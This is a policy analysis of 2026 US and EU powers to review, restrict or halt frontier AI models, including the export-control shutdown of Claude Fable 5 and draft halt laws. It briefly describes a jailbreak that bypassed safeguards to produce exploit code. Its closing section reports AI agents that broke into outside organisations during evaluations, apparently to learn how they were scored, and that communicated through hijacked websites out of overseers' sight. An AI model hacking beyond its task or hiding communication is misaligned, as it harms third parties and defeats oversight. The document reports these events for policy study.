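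A capability threshold is closest to the actual concern, but it requires testing a model before knowing whether it needs full review. A sensible compromise would use a low computing threshold to trigger a short screening test, then require full review only for models that did well on dangerous tasks. Efficient models like V3 could still fall below the computing threshold, so the agency would also need authority to require review of a model based on its measured abilities.

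### How many reviewers a deadline requires

A simple calculation can put numbers on Khan's warning, for the Institute for Security and Technology, about CAISI's capacity. It rests on these assumptions, none of which comes from a bill:

- Five developers each submit six models a year, including major updates, for a total of 30 reviews.
- Each review takes one team 20 working days, including the report.
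- A team works 240 days a year, so it can complete 12 reviews.
- The agency has one month to review each model. After that, the developer may release it unreviewed.
- Submissions arrive at random, an average of 2.5 a month, and unfinished work does not carry over.

Reviewing 30 models a year at 20 team-days each takes 600 team-days. At 240 days per team, that is work for 2.5 teams, so three could handle it if the models arrived evenly through the year. With random arrivals, four or more models would come in during about one month in four, and three teams could review only three of them. The table shows the average result over a year.

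| Teams | Models released unreviewed, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 0.2 |

To make unreviewed releases rare, an agency would therefore need about twice the staff that the simple division suggests. If each model needed two teams at once, perhaps one for biology and one for hacking, six teams would do no better than the three in the table. CAISI had completed just over 40 assessments by May 2026, or roughly 16 a year since its founding in late 2023, and some of those were probably smaller than a full pre-release review.

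The assumption of random arrivals makes the agency's job look easier than it would be. Developers often launch within days of a rival, so real submissions would probably bunch together more. A developer worried about its results could also choose to submit in a busy month. The agency could review the riskiest models first, but it would have to identify them from the developers' own documents before testing any models.

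An extension like the one in Gottheimer's bill would let reviewers catch up after a busy month. Congress could also end automatic release only for models that did well on the dangerous tasks in a screening test. The developers of those models would face delays if the agency were understaffed, but far fewer models would have to wait.

### Alternatives to a single test before launch

Repeated review would ease both the staffing problem and the problem of outdated results. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes evaluating models during training as well as after it. If the results are not good enough, regulators could require more tests, more safeguards or further training before allowing a release. Reviewers who had already studied earlier versions would have less to do in the final month, but they would still need to test the final model, because late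 training can change what it does.

The FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach with its ongoing assessments of the largest developers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) goes further by proposing that evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in the developer's offices. METR carried out the first assessment of this kind in March 2026. An embedded evaluator can examine how a company monitors its models, which no test through an outside connection would reveal. The method needs experienced people for long periods, though, and they are already scarce.

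A staged release, which starts with a few trusted users, produces evidence from real work and lets the developer withdraw a model before many people depend on it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used staged releases for cyber models. The government's request that OpenAI stagger the release of GPT-5.6 was its first to restrict an American model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). By July the companies' lists of trusted partners needed government approval, according to CNBC reporting cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, although a White House official said participation was voluntary. Trusted users may never try what a criminal would try, so a first stage without incidents is weak evidence of safety. The method doesn't work once a developer publishes the weights.

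When a model is known to have a dangerous skill, reviewers can also test its safeguards by measuring how much work an attacker needs to get around them. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute needed about 10 minutes to get around one model's biological safeguards, but more than seven hours for another model released six months later. A regulator could require safeguards to withstand, say, 40 hours of expert effort and raise that minimum over time. This would be a clearer standard than "acceptable risk", but a cleverer attacker might find a shortcut the day after the test. The developer would then have to repair the safeguard and submit it for another test, even if the model hadn't changed.

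## The government shutdown of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic had to repair the safeguards of a model it had already released, although no law required the model to pass a safety test. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both down for everyone. This was the first known use of export controls against a specific frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

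### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Both were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, used separate AI systems called classifiers to check for misuse. When they detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which lacked the cyber safeguards, only to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure.

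Anthropic warned at launch that it probably couldn't rule out a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful tasks. Outside testers had found none in over 1,000 hours, though the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial.

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a narrower weakness. They bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials consulted the NSA about the findings and urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic's Fable 5*, a summary of press reports. Dario Amodei asked for more time and information but made no commitment, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making a "bad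 decision".

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company, "until further notice", to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers that night.

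Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would comply with the directive but disagreed with it. It said that officials had given it only verbal evidence and that other public models could find the same flaws. It argued that no developer could release a new model if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall. It still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

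*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both Anthropic's account and a very different one from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the administration had acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or pull the model.

Anthropic later tried to reproduce the results on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the shutdown deprived attackers of nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic obviously stood to benefit from this finding, but unlike Sacks's phrase, it is specific enough for anyone with Amazon's report to check.

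After two weeks of talks, Lutnick wrote on 26 June that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, in a letter published by Semafor (*US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies got access. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

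By Anthropic's dates, the controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and the public got it back after 19. The first Mythos 5 users waited 14 days. Bove (2026) rounded the length down in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Anthropic made both technical and political concessions. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. It also promised to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, notify them quickly of significant jailbreaks, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and work with the government and other companies on a common voluntary standard. Lutnick had cited Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks proactively, according to a Reuters report relayed by DW. Early access was voluntary under Executive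 Order 14409, but Anthropic could hardly refuse it after the shutdown.

### The legal basis and the case against it

Lutnick relied on the Export Administration Regulations and never ordered Anthropic to switch off its models for Americans. The regulations require licences for sending certain goods and technology abroad. They also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a company immediately, without public consultation, by sending it an "is informed" letter. It had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

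Lawyers disagreed mainly about whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A customer sends a prompt and gets an answer, but the model's weights never leave the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argued that such access probably doesn't release the technology. The Commerce Department had said in 2016 that potential access isn't a release, and it had treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. That suggests existing law doesn't clearly cover such use, though legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt.

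The department could answer that access can eventually amount to a transfer, because a foreign company can train its own model on many of a stronger model's answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic has often complained about it. The Harvard Law Review essay compared it to reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can reconstruct something like the source code from a finished program, but the regulations don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

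Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggested another basis, that an answer explaining how to build or use a cyber weapon might itself be controlled technology. This theory fits the stated danger better, but by itself it supports blocking only those answers. To justify barring foreigners from the whole model, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop them, which was the fact in dispute.

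Both provisions that Lutnick cited were also problematic. One covers military-intelligence uses by a defined group of countries that includes Russia and China, but his order identified no such use and applied to nearly every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It fits a new AI model more naturally, but it doesn't settle whether access to a model is an export. The Biden administration had written a rule that put model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

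On 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein thought the government's legal authority was plausible on its face. The Harvard Law Review essay, which could draw on the letter's text, described the legal backing as "novel and uncertain".

No court ruled on the shutdown. Legion LegalTech, an American company whose software developers include Canadians, sued the government on 23 June. It called the harm from losing Fable 5 "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its law firm, Spencer Fane. A longer suspension might have produced a ruling. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from the usual judicial review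 of federal agencies, so a challenger has to rely on narrower claims, such as that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

Congress had little more success in getting an explanation. On 18 June a group of House members asked the Commerce Department for its legal authorities, its method of evaluating models and its plans for future cases (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

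### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

Before Fable 5 returned, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month and expected that it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect the government to approve each customer. The preview opened on 26 June to around 20 companies.

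Sam Altman told his staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", The Information reported. He wrote that OpenAI had told officials this was "not our preferred long term model", and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. OpenAI sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it. Its executives said they couldn't share details of how the White House made its choices, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*.

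Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI linked the restriction to Executive Order 14409, because the agencies hadn't yet built the testing framework the order called for. According to Quartz (2026), CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer CAISI's questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after what it described as a green light from the government.

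Altman sounded more positive that day, saying OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with officials and calling the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). His two positions are compatible, since a company can learn from a government's tests without wanting officials to choose its customers. Those officials had also just let OpenAI launch the model, and the company would need their goodwill for its next one.

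### Acting without a new law

The administration could point out that its order took effect within hours. A Commerce Department spokesman told Fortune (2026) that two weeks of work had protected both security and America's lead in AI. For GPT-5.6, the government only had to make a request, and OpenAI had good reason to cooperate because it had just seen the government force a competitor's models offline. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, was alarmed by this power and called it "a standing policy tool" that officials could use against any inconvenient company, according to TechCentral.

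The shutdown suggests that the government can act quickly, but its power under export controls has gaps. Export controls address foreign access, so an American criminal could still have used Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to sort its customers by nationality. A developer that builds such a check could keep serving Americans under the next order. Export controls are also poorly suited to open-weight models, because the regulations generally exempt published software. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argued that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. The developer's servers are a chokepoint for a hosted model, which explains why the June order was effective.

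### Criteria, time limits and appeal

Anthropic, Rozenshtein and Dean Ball all wanted clearer rules. Ball, who now works at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity, thought the administration was right to worry about catastrophic risks. He objected that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. He expected that officials without a standard would refuse every request for a public release. This proved too pessimistic, as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were released within two weeks, though neither release came with a public standard.

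Ball's point about cost has held up better. He explained in Hyperdimensional that developers earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay is expensive. Lutnick's letter had no end date, and Anthropic had to negotiate an end to the order. A deadline would have forced the department to renew the order or drop it, and an appeal would have let someone outside the dispute examine Amazon's evidence. The emergency orders proposed in Congress would create a power designed for this purpose, with conditions that legislators can debate in advance.

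Published criteria would be harder to write, because the industry has no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic proposed scoring each one on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily others could find it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score very low on the scale's first point, because weaker models could do the same. Anthropic designed the scale after its own model was recalled, so a regulator would want someone else to set the thresholds. But even an imperfect scale would have given the two sides a common way to argue about the evidence.

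### Room for favouritism

Many observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. The government had already blacklisted the company over its limits on military use, and in February it had told all federal agencies to stop using its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber skills. Ball said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

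The administration also restricted OpenAI two weeks later, which makes a pure vendetta less likely, although it treated OpenAI more gently.

| Point | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the restriction began | Three days after release | At launch |
| Means | Licence requirement, with a threat of prosecution | Request |
| Access at first | Nobody | About 20 approved companies |
| Time to general release | 19 days after the shutdown | 13 days after the limited launch |

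Timing explains part of the difference, because officials can ask a company to hold back a new model more easily than they can limit one that people already use. But officials had also tried and failed to stop Anthropic's release beforehand, according to an Axios report relayed by 9to5Mac. Anthropic's refusals may therefore explain the harsher treatment just as well as its politics do. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, offered a less sinister explanation, that the government believed Anthropic when it advertised its model as dangerous.

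Officials could have favoured one company without anyone being able to demonstrate it, because there was no public standard against which to compare the two decisions. The episode doesn't prove that they did.

### What the missing criteria leave unknown

It is still unclear how dangerous the government thought the jailbreak was, or how strong a model's safeguards must be to avoid another order. Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old ones, its view is hard to reconcile with the reason for the shutdown, unless the NSA had evidence that CAISI lacked or officials wanted protection against even minor bypasses.

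The reason for lifting the controls is just as uncertain. In the 26 June letter, Lutnick mentioned an assessment of "diversion risks" and a commitment by Anthropic to work on "protocols and standards and releases", but didn't elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The new classifier may have satisfied him, or Anthropic's promise of closer cooperation may have mattered more. A developer with a similar model would work on stronger filters in the first case and on its relations with Washington in the second.

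## How a legal power to halt a model would work

In June, Anthropic had no published standard to meet, no end date for the order and no clear way to appeal. A statute could supply all three. Legislators would have to decide what triggers an order, how strong the evidence must be, who decides, and whether the developer gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem. They would also have to decide how long an order lasts, how it is reviewed, what the penalty is for disobeying it, and when it must be lifted. A mistake on one point can make the other provisions ineffective. For example, a huge fine achieves little if the trigger is so narrow that officials can never issue an order.

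Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) contains the most detailed halt power before Congress. The table summarises the July 2026 text from the U.S. House of Representatives.

| Part of the power | July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| Trigger | "Imminent catastrophic risk" from developing, deploying or internally using a frontier model |
| Standard of proof | A preliminary determination for a provisional order; a written finding for a final one |
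| Decision-maker | The Commerce Secretary |
| Notice and chance to cure | Before the order, unless the danger is too close |
| Duration | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, renewable on a fresh finding |
| Review | A hearing in the department, then the federal district court in Washington |
| Penalty | Up to $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations |
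| Conditions for lifting | Stated in the order; the Secretary must rescind it once the developer meets them |

### What the Commerce Secretary would have to show

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage. Read literally, the definition covers a present risk of an attack that may still be far off. A model that already gives novices otherwise unavailable help with a pathogen could qualify even if nobody is planning an attack. A judge who gave "imminent" its everyday meaning might disagree, and the Secretary's power over most biological risks would depend on which reading the courts adopted.

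The definition also bears on Anthropic's main argument in June, that other public models could write the same exploit. It excludes information that people can easily find elsewhere, but only if the source is not a foundation model, so Anthropic's argument would fail under that exclusion. The company could still rely on another clause, which covers help with weapons only if the help "is not publicly available". Congress could remove this ambiguity by stating whether a competitor's model counts as a public source.

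At a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define the phrase. In federal contracting, where agencies use it when suspending suppliers, it means enough information for a reasonable belief, which is a fairly low standard. The Secretary would also have to apply any methods the department had published for judging the danger, but the bill doesn't require it to publish any. Without published methods, the Secretary would have less to prove, and developers would again have to guess what officials want.

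The Secretary could issue a narrow order that restricts only certain users or uses, or that bars a model from operating without a particular safeguard. In June, such an order could have required Anthropic to block the reported technique while customers kept using the rest of Fable 5. An order would also apply to fine-tuned, compressed or merged versions of the model, and to later models trained largely on its outputs, so the developer couldn't escape it by releasing a slightly altered copy.

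A developer could apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days. The bill does not limit the number of renewals, so a halt could last for years. But the Secretary would have to make a new finding every 90 days, based on the facts at that time.

### Where the courts come in

No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except to hear a claim that the halt power or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. The Secretary could let a provisional order run its full 45 days without ever issuing a final one. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a shutdown of that length could begin and end without ordinary judicial review.

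The bill has some protection against this. The developer could ask for a hearing, although the Secretary would choose the hearing officer. The Secretary couldn't issue a second provisional order against the same conduct unless the facts were materially different. The Secretary would also have to send each order to four congressional committees within three days. The bill requires publication only of final orders, renewals and rescissions, so the public might not learn why a model had been unavailable for six weeks.

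After a final order, the developer could sue, but the order would stay in force unless the court suspended it. The judge could overturn it only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Under this test, a judge asks whether the Secretary considered the evidence and gave a rational explanation, and may uphold a decision he or she would not have made. Under Anthropic's October draft, the judge would instead decide without deference, before any halt began.

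The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes section 8 as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This would bind the president too, and a developer could sue over an export-control order issued for that reason. But an official who cited a lesser danger, such as ordinary hacking, could argue that the limit didn't apply. The government would then have to follow a stricter procedure for a catastrophic danger than for a smaller one. The clause would also complicate the AI Kill Switch Act if Congress passed both, because another law could authorise such a halt only if it expressly mentioned section 8.

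A developer with $36.5 billion in annual revenue takes in $100 million a day, ten times the maximum daily fine for one violation, so it could in theory pay the fine and carry on. The threat of prison would probably matter more, because the executives making that decision would face it themselves.

### The gap below an imminent catastrophe

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that the government would see a lot but could "still only act on large events". Three of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident require no actual harm. For instance, a developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. But the Secretary could halt the model only if the theft created an imminent catastrophic risk.

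The same gap affects the licensed evaluators (IVOs). If an evaluator finds serious weaknesses in a company's safeguards, but no imminent danger, and recommends repairs, the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do. If it plans to do nothing, the evaluator can report that its response is inadequate, but the bill doesn't expressly list refusing a repair among the violations that carry a fine. The department's regulations might make some repairs compulsory, since the bill calls for rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

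Lori Trahan's November revision would add corrective orders, which could fill this gap by letting the government require a repair without stopping the model. These orders could reasonably have a lower threshold, because a developer that received one by mistake would lose some engineering time instead of its whole business. Trahan's unreleased text would have to specify who could issue an order and how a company could contest it.

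### Other triggers in Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that a company could owe up to $20 million a day for ignoring the order and up to $2 million a day for not having a working kill switch. The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered. This would let officials update what triggers an order as models change, but nobody would know how broad the power was until CISA had written its rules.

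The requirement to have a switch addresses a practical problem that the FRONTIER Act's halt power does not. An order to stop is useless if the company can't carry it out, perhaps because copies of the model are running on a partner's servers. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* (2026) also argues that a shutdown law needs a tested procedure as well as a clear trigger.

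Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. Jacobs promises "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The announcement doesn't specify which official would hold this authority or how long an order could last. The sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the text. "Immediate" could be an even narrower trigger than the FRONTIER Act's "imminent", which expressly includes an impending risk.

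The Senate draft reported in September would create a power to block unsafe releases and a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Stan, relaying Reuters, named the negotiators as Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They hadn't agreed on how much power the government should have. If the law let officials block a model because its developer had been careless, the duty of care could support a halt before danger became imminent. Otherwise, it might lead only to lawsuits after an injury.

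Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would ban the release of any model whose developer refuses to take part in the Energy Department's tests. Officials would not need to judge the model's risk. They could easily prove a refusal, and the developer could end the ban by cooperating.

The bills by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause AI development without requiring a finding about any particular model. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains that the House version would stop developers from training or modifying models above 10^25 operations, or deploying unreleased ones. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. Some violations could bring 20 years in prison. Slow hiring would prolong the pause, whereas under OpenAI's blueprint an overworked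 agency loses its chance to review a model. A Congress that disliked AI could also extend it by withholding the department's funding.

Any of these bills would need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, then either President Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers. By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. Even if they all voted together, they would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (2026), thought that strong standalone rules would probably fall short of that, but he saw some signs of a supermajority for kill switches. That seems plausible, because the AI Kill Switch Act has a Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, who also co-chairs a new cross-party House caucus on AI safety.

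### The European Commission's power since August 2026

The European Union already has the power to halt a model. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained authority to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can request under Article 93 that a provider restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $36.5 billion in revenue, 3% is about $1.1 billion, or roughly what the FRONTIER Act's maximum fine for one violation would total over 110 days.

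The Commission usually has several steps to take before it reaches that point. It can demand documents from the provider, and if these aren't enough, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also investigate after a warning from its scientific panel. Before requesting a measure, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding.

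The European trigger is much broader than the FRONTIER Act's. The Commission can act where a measure is "necessary and appropriate", without showing that a catastrophe is imminent, and the article sets no expiry date for the measure. This gives the Commission more room to act early, but leaves developers less certain about when it will act or how long a restriction will last. The provider can sue in the EU's courts, but that doesn't automatically suspend the measure. The decision applies only to the EU market, so a company could keep offering the model elsewhere.

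The Commission does not appear to have restricted or withdrawn a model in the first four months. It may have asked for documents or begun a dialogue without announcing it. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the act, which reduces the number of possible early cases.

### An evaluator finds an imminent risk

Suppose an evaluator decides on 1 March that a popular chatbot gives novices serious help with making a pathogen, that its filters are easy to bypass, and that the risk is imminent. The developer disagrees and wants to keep the model online. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer of this size to employ a licensed evaluator.

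Under the July bill, the evaluator must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary by 4 March. If the Secretary thinks there is no time for a warning, a provisional order could take effect on 5 March, as soon as the department serves it. The developer must then promptly get a chance to fix the problem, and a good enough filter could end the case within days.

If the dispute continues, the developer has until 15 March to ask for a hearing. A request on the last day would give the department until 14 April to decide. The provisional order lapses on 19 April, so the Secretary would then have five days to issue a final order. A final order issued on 14 April would last until 13 July unless renewed. If the developer sued the next day, it would have a court schedule by 25 April, over seven weeks after its model went offline. It could shorten that wait by asking for a hearing at once.

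The Secretary could also ignore the referral, because the bill sets no deadline for acting on it. Section 8 would bar any other federal official from ordering a halt on the same grounds. A single Cabinet member could therefore leave the model in use, even if the evaluator and the under secretary for AI security both wanted it stopped.

Anthropic's draft also gives the evaluator 72 hours to alert the department, but as Baker Botts explained, only a federal judge could then order a halt. If the department took a week to prepare its case and the judge took five more days, the earliest halt would come on 16 March. Both periods are guesses, and a judge might act faster in an emergency. If the judge didn't think the danger was near enough, the model would stay online.

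Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI could recommend a better filter but not require one. A voluntary standards body could penalise or expel the developer, but the model would stay on sale.

| Proposal | Earliest compulsory halt in this example | Who decides | If the developer refuses to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| July FRONTIER Act | 5 March | Commerce Secretary | Fines, a court order and possible prison |
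| Anthropic's draft | 16 March | Federal judge | The judge's order is enforceable; until then the model stays in use |
| OpenAI's blueprint | None | Developer | Publicity and possible lawsuits |
| Voluntary standards body | None | Developer | Expulsion or a contractual penalty |

A careful developer would probably fix the filter within days under any of the four proposals. The outcomes would differ mainly when the company and the evaluator disagree about the evidence, or when a repair would take the product offline for weeks.

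### The cost of halting a safe model and of leaving a dangerous one in use

A regulator can stop a model that was safe, or leave a dangerous one in use. Making orders harder to issue reduces the first error and increases the second. A simple calculation shows how the two compare over a ten-day investigation. All its numbers are invented:

- Taking the model offline costs the developer and its users $20 million a day.
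- If the evaluator is right, each day online carries a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe.
- A catastrophe would cost $100 billion.
- A halt removes the whole risk, and after ten days the investigators know whether the evaluator was right.

If the evaluator is right, each day the model stays online has an expected cost of 0.2% of $100 billion, or $200 million. Halting the model is cheaper when the evaluator has more than a 10% chance of being right, because 10% of $200 million is $20 million, the cost of halting it.

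| Chance that the evaluator is right | Cost of a ten-day halt | Expected cost of ten more days online |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $200 million | $40 million |
| 10% | $200 million | $200 million |
| 30% | $200 million | $600 million |
| 80% | $200 million | $1.6 billion |

In an ordinary civil case, a party has to show that its claim is more likely than not to be true. On these numbers, a model with a 30% chance of being dangerous would stay online under that rule, at an expected loss of $600 million, to save $200 million. This is the best argument for letting officials act first on preliminary evidence, as the FRONTIER Act does. The argument supports only a short halt, because investigators should know much more after ten days. If they then put the chance of danger at 2%, the model should go back online.

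Other assumptions can reverse the result. If attackers could get nearly the same help from another public model, a halt might remove only a tenth of the risk. It would then prevent at most $20 million in harm a day, no more than it cost, so it wouldn't be worthwhile even if the evaluator was certainly right. That is why Anthropic's comparison with other models mattered so much in June. If hospitals and security teams relied on the model, a halt might cost $100 million a day, and the threshold would rise to 50%.

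The calculation also assumes that the regulator is honest. An official who can halt a model on a 10% suspicion can easily claim that much suspicion about a company the president dislikes. Time limits and a hearing reduce the damage from such an order, whereas a higher standard of proof would also block orders issued in good faith. The evaluator's reliability is the hardest number to estimate, because catastrophes are so rare that nobody knows whether its alarms are right half the time or 2% of the time.

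### Why "imminent" may be too late for published weights

With the same invented numbers, a dangerous model would carry a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each day. If the developer hosted the model and officials halted it after ten days, the total chance would be about 2%. If the developer had published the weights instead, the risk would continue after the order, and the chance would reach about 52% over a year.

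The July FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly worked with them to get around an order, but not a stranger who had already downloaded the model. So the Secretary would have to act before publication. That is when the danger is hardest to call imminent, because nobody outside the company has the model yet and an attacker might need months to learn how to use it.

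The bill's phrase "present or impending" might cover a planned publication, but the Secretary would first have to know about it. A developer that had already offered a model through a chatbot would have to report on the risks of publishing its weights "before, or concurrently with" publishing them, so the government could learn of the release at the same moment as everyone else. Even if the government heard earlier, the Secretary would usually have to give notice and a chance to cure before issuing an order, and a defiant company could publish in the meantime. The Secretary could skip the notice, but would have to decide quickly that there was no time for it.

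A blocked developer might also argue that the halt violates its right to free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, though the ruling doesn't settle whether model weights are protected. Courts are especially suspicious of orders that prevent publication. A law that covered only models with demonstrated dangerous abilities and imposed a fixed delay would be easier to defend than a general power to forbid publication.

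Congress could require, say, 30 days' notice before a developer published the weights of such a model. During that time the Secretary could block publication if the evidence showed a "significant risk", the term Anthropic used in its June framework, without proof that an attack was near. Researchers and small companies would wait a month for a few of the most capable open-weight models. The Secretary could later lift a mistaken block, but nobody could undo the publication of weights that should have been blocked.

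## Whether a halt should reach training and internal use

A closed model can do harm before its release. Someone can steal its weights, or it can attack other computers while its developer is testing it. The developer can use it to build a stronger model, which may be nearly finished before officials finish reviewing the first. A rule that applies only at release prevents none of this. The FRONTIER Act's halt power would cover development and internal use, while Anthropic's June framework included no express power to stop either.

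### Harm before release

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation, though nobody had asked them to attack the company. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated and reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scoring them.

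Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests that went back to April. One of those models was for internal use only. The company reported a fourth case on 9 September, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Reuters had also found that OpenAI's agents used more than ten previously undisclosed websites to communicate without permission. In the spring the agents had taken over a German website and used it as a message board, and OpenAI officials knew for weeks before the public did.

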